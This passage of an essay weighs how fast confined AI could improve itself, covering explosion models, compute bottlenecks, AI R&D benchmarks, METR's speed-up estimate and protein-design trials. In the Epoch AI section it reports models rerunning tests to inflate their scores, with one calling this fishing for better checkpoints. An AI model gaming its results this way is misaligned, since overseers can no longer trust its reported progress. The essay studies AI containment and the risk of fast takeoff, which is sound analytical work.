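Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought modelled how fast AI could improve in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that AI did all the research and that the number of chips stayed fixed, so progress could come only from better software. When software becomes twice as efficient, it needs half the computing power for the same performance. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, which do more research and improve the software again.

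Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. The model represents this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce then grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if r is below 1.

The time needed to double the total research changes by a factor of 2^(1−r) at each step. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 days:

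| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 650 days | 3,028 days | 128 times |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 1,000 days | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | 29 days | 579 days | 4,096 times |

A modest change in r cuts the time from more than eight years to nineteen months, and the faster case also ends with much better software. With r fixed at 1.2, the formula predicts infinite progress after about 770 days. That can't happen, so Davidson and Houlden made r fall as software approaches the best that the chips could support.

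They guessed that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that handing over the research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. From these guesses and another about how much further software could improve, they estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

Those percentages are at least as uncertain as r, whose range runs from values at which progress fizzles out to values at which it explodes. The model also assumes that AI can already do every part of the research, so it can't show how long a confined system would take to reach that point.

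### Waiting for the chips

The main objection is that AI systems doing research need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory has 10,000 chips and a useful test occupies 1,000 of them for a day, it can run ten tests a day, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With computing power C and research labour L each starting at 1 and given equal weight, the speed of progress is

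speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If C stays at 1 and ρ is −1, even unlimited labour can only double the speed. The ceiling is about 5.7 times if ρ is −0.4, and 32 times if it is −0.2. Amdahl's law sets a similar ceiling on work with a slow human step, but here the slow step is a queue for hardware.

Davidson has replied that better researchers can get more out of each experiment. They can test ideas on small models, stop hopeless runs early and skip tests whose results they can predict. More efficient software also lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments of a given size as research goes on. This argument is persuasive for ideas that work the same way in small and large models, but less so for ideas that matter only at the largest scale, because that scale keeps growing.

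The available data can't yet show how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from the records of leading AI companies. In one version of their model, each could easily replace the other. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they found almost the opposite. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise and that the best remedy is to run experiments. For instance, a company could give two similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover.

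### A brain in a basement

Steve Byrnes, who had defended oracles against Gwern's essay, expects much more sudden progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small group with ordinary resources builds a superintelligence before most people notice that it is close.

Byrnes thinks the outer layer of the human brain runs a fairly simple learning method, which took our species from stone tools to spacecraft without a smarter teacher. In his view, language models lack this method and get their abilities from human writing. He expects that once somebody finds it, running it will take very little computing power by the standards of today's data centres. He guesses that turning an unimpressive-looking version into a superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further work.

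If that is right, the argument about scarce chips is much weaker, and so is any plan to tighten a box gradually as the system inside gets more capable. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year.

Nobody has found the method, so no one can measure how fast it would improve. The human example also involves a lot of contact with the world. A person takes about two decades to become an engineer, and spends them among other people, handling objects and making mistakes. A machine could get through the reading much faster, but people also had to smelt ore and crash prototypes to get from stone tools to spacecraft. The 2026 proofs are some evidence that language models can go further than Byrnes expected, although mathematics is the subject where a system can do the most without acting outside the box.

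### What happened when AI tried AI research

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests whether current models can do a piece of this research alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and neither AI had seen it. The test measured how much of that method's improvement the two models could match.

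Sol achieved 35% on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and left out the gains from rerunning tests. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still fell short of its results. So the models struggle to carry out the right idea as well as to find it.

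When they got stuck, both models ran nearly identical tests over and over and kept the best scores. The best of 20 runs of a useless method will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Human researchers caught the problem by reviewing the work. A confined system that marked its own research this way, with nobody checking, could adopt a long series of changes that did nothing.

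A broader test had similar results. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how 13 models did on 45 research tasks, from choosing training data to making models run faster. A model starts each task with a working solution, and its mark is the share of the gap to the theoretical best score that it closes. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

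Those scores aren't percentages of what people could achieve, since on some tasks no one could reach the theoretical best. Each attempt also had at most 12 hours on a single advanced chip, which is very little for research on pre-training. But Yi and Gosai saw models stop early, test the wrong ideas and look for shortcuts, and more chips wouldn't fix those problems.

Both tests count only improvements that a computer can score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) warns that much AI research is harder to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who posed the questions rejected both results.

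### Twice as fast, with people in the loop

One month after Epoch AI's test, the evaluation group METR published a seemingly opposite result. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

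METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

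METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, which is mild evidence against the strongest version of the computing objection.

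The two findings are compatible. Epoch AI asked whether a model could complete a research project by itself, while METR studied a company where people choose the projects, notice bad ideas and give the models the tasks that models do well. A model that can't finish any project alone could still double a company's pace by doing the tasks that take up half of people's working time.

Neither group studied a sealed system. Epoch AI's agents came closer, because they worked in a sandbox with no internet access. But people supplied the goal, the starting code and the chips, and the agents weren't improving themselves. Anthropic's staff and models had the resources of a whole company, and METR's figure doesn't separate the gains that needed those resources from those a model could have made in a box.

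A doubling also doesn't show whether the next one will come sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is again the question about r. A company that gives its researchers a much better tool would also speed up once, then continue at the new pace. One jump in speed is consistent with either compounding acceleration or a one-time gain, and it will take another year or so of measurements to tell which is happening.

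### When the answer is in a laboratory

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a rate that thinking doesn't change.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists are short of measurements from bigger accelerators, and cleverer theories can't fully replace them.
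- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics rule some things out entirely.

A box adds to the human constraints and can worsen the shortage of data. The other three constraints would slow an unboxed AI just as much. Amodei expected very capable AI working freely with laboratories to make biology progress about ten times faster, even though he imagined it thinking 10 to 100 times faster than people and running as millions of copies.

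Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with 30 days of thought followed by a 30-day experiment. The times below are invented.

| Arrangement | Rounds | Thought per round | Experiment per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 10 | 30 days | 30 days | 600 days |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 10 | 0.3 days | 30 days | 303 days |
| The same AI in a box, with 2 days to pass work in and out | 10 | 0.3 days | 32 days | 323 days |
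| AI chooses better experiments | 5 | 0.3 days | 30 days | 152 days |
| Robots speed up the experiments | 10 | 0.3 days | 10 days | 103 days |

Thinking 100 times faster doesn't halve the total, because the experiments alone take 300 days. Thinking a million times faster would save only three more days. The box adds 20 days, or about 7%, which is small compared with the time the experiments take. If each experiment took an hour instead, a two-day handover would make up nearly all of the delay.

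Choosing better experiments helps much more than thinking faster, and a boxed system can do it. In 2025 OpenAI let GPT-5 redesign a standard procedure for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, and scientists carried out each version and uploaded the results. After several rounds, the procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. This arrangement is very close to the hospital's approved-actions stage, with people doing all the bench work. The model still learned from the world one round at a time. The task suited the approach because each result was a simple count.

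Laboratories can also use machines instead of people to run experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which the model proposed experiments and machines ran them. This approach cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. But an AI that controls a laboratory can act on the physical world in many ways, so the developer gives up some confinement in exchange for faster rounds of experiments.

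### Designing proteins without touching one

Protein design shows how far a system can get before it needs an experiment. The task is to invent a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. A computer can propose a shape and predict whether it will fit the target, but confirming the prediction requires a laboratory experiment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. According to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), about 11% of the designs bound.

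With an 11% success rate, a laboratory that tested 30 designs would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that worked, assuming each design's chance was independent. Design inside the box can therefore replace much of the blind searching that used to require testing tens of thousands of candidates. The laboratory still has to test the designs, because nobody knows beforehand which of the 30 will work.

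Anthropic ran a larger trial earlier in the year. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models spent 24 to 48 hours designing proteins, with no human input into any design decision. Of the 1,320 designs with reliable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their targets. The two companies chose different targets and methods, so these rates don't show whose models are better.

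Claude's rankings were informative. 49% of the designs it ranked first for a target bound to that target. But the prediction software behind the rankings was far from perfect. On 3,532 older designs that laboratories had tested, the best combination of programs had an average precision of 0.66, where 1 would mean ranking every working design above every failure.

Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested the designs, reported that none of those for one target, a protein called MBP, bound to it. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, all 30 would fail less than once in 10,000 times. The failures must have had something in common, such as a feature of MBP that the software models badly. One batch of laboratory tests showed that there was a problem, whereas more computing time in the box might only have produced more designs with the same flaw.

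This wasn't a sealed system either. Claude could reach an approved list of websites, use email and spend up to $50,000 on cloud computing in a campaign. It downloaded open-source design programs that other scientists had trained on decades of laboratory measurements. A developer could have put copies of those programs in a box beforehand, and working there would probably have hindered Claude little on this task, but it would still have depended on those earlier experiments.

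Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. The protein still has to change what the target does, survive in the body and avoid harming the patient, and each of those needs slower tests than the last.

The hospital has to test a timetable on its real waiting list to see whether patients wait less. The AI could draft ten timetables in a minute, but if each needs three months of use to show a result, testing them one after another will take two and a half years. Ten hospitals could test one each and finish in three months, but someone would have to persuade them all to take part.
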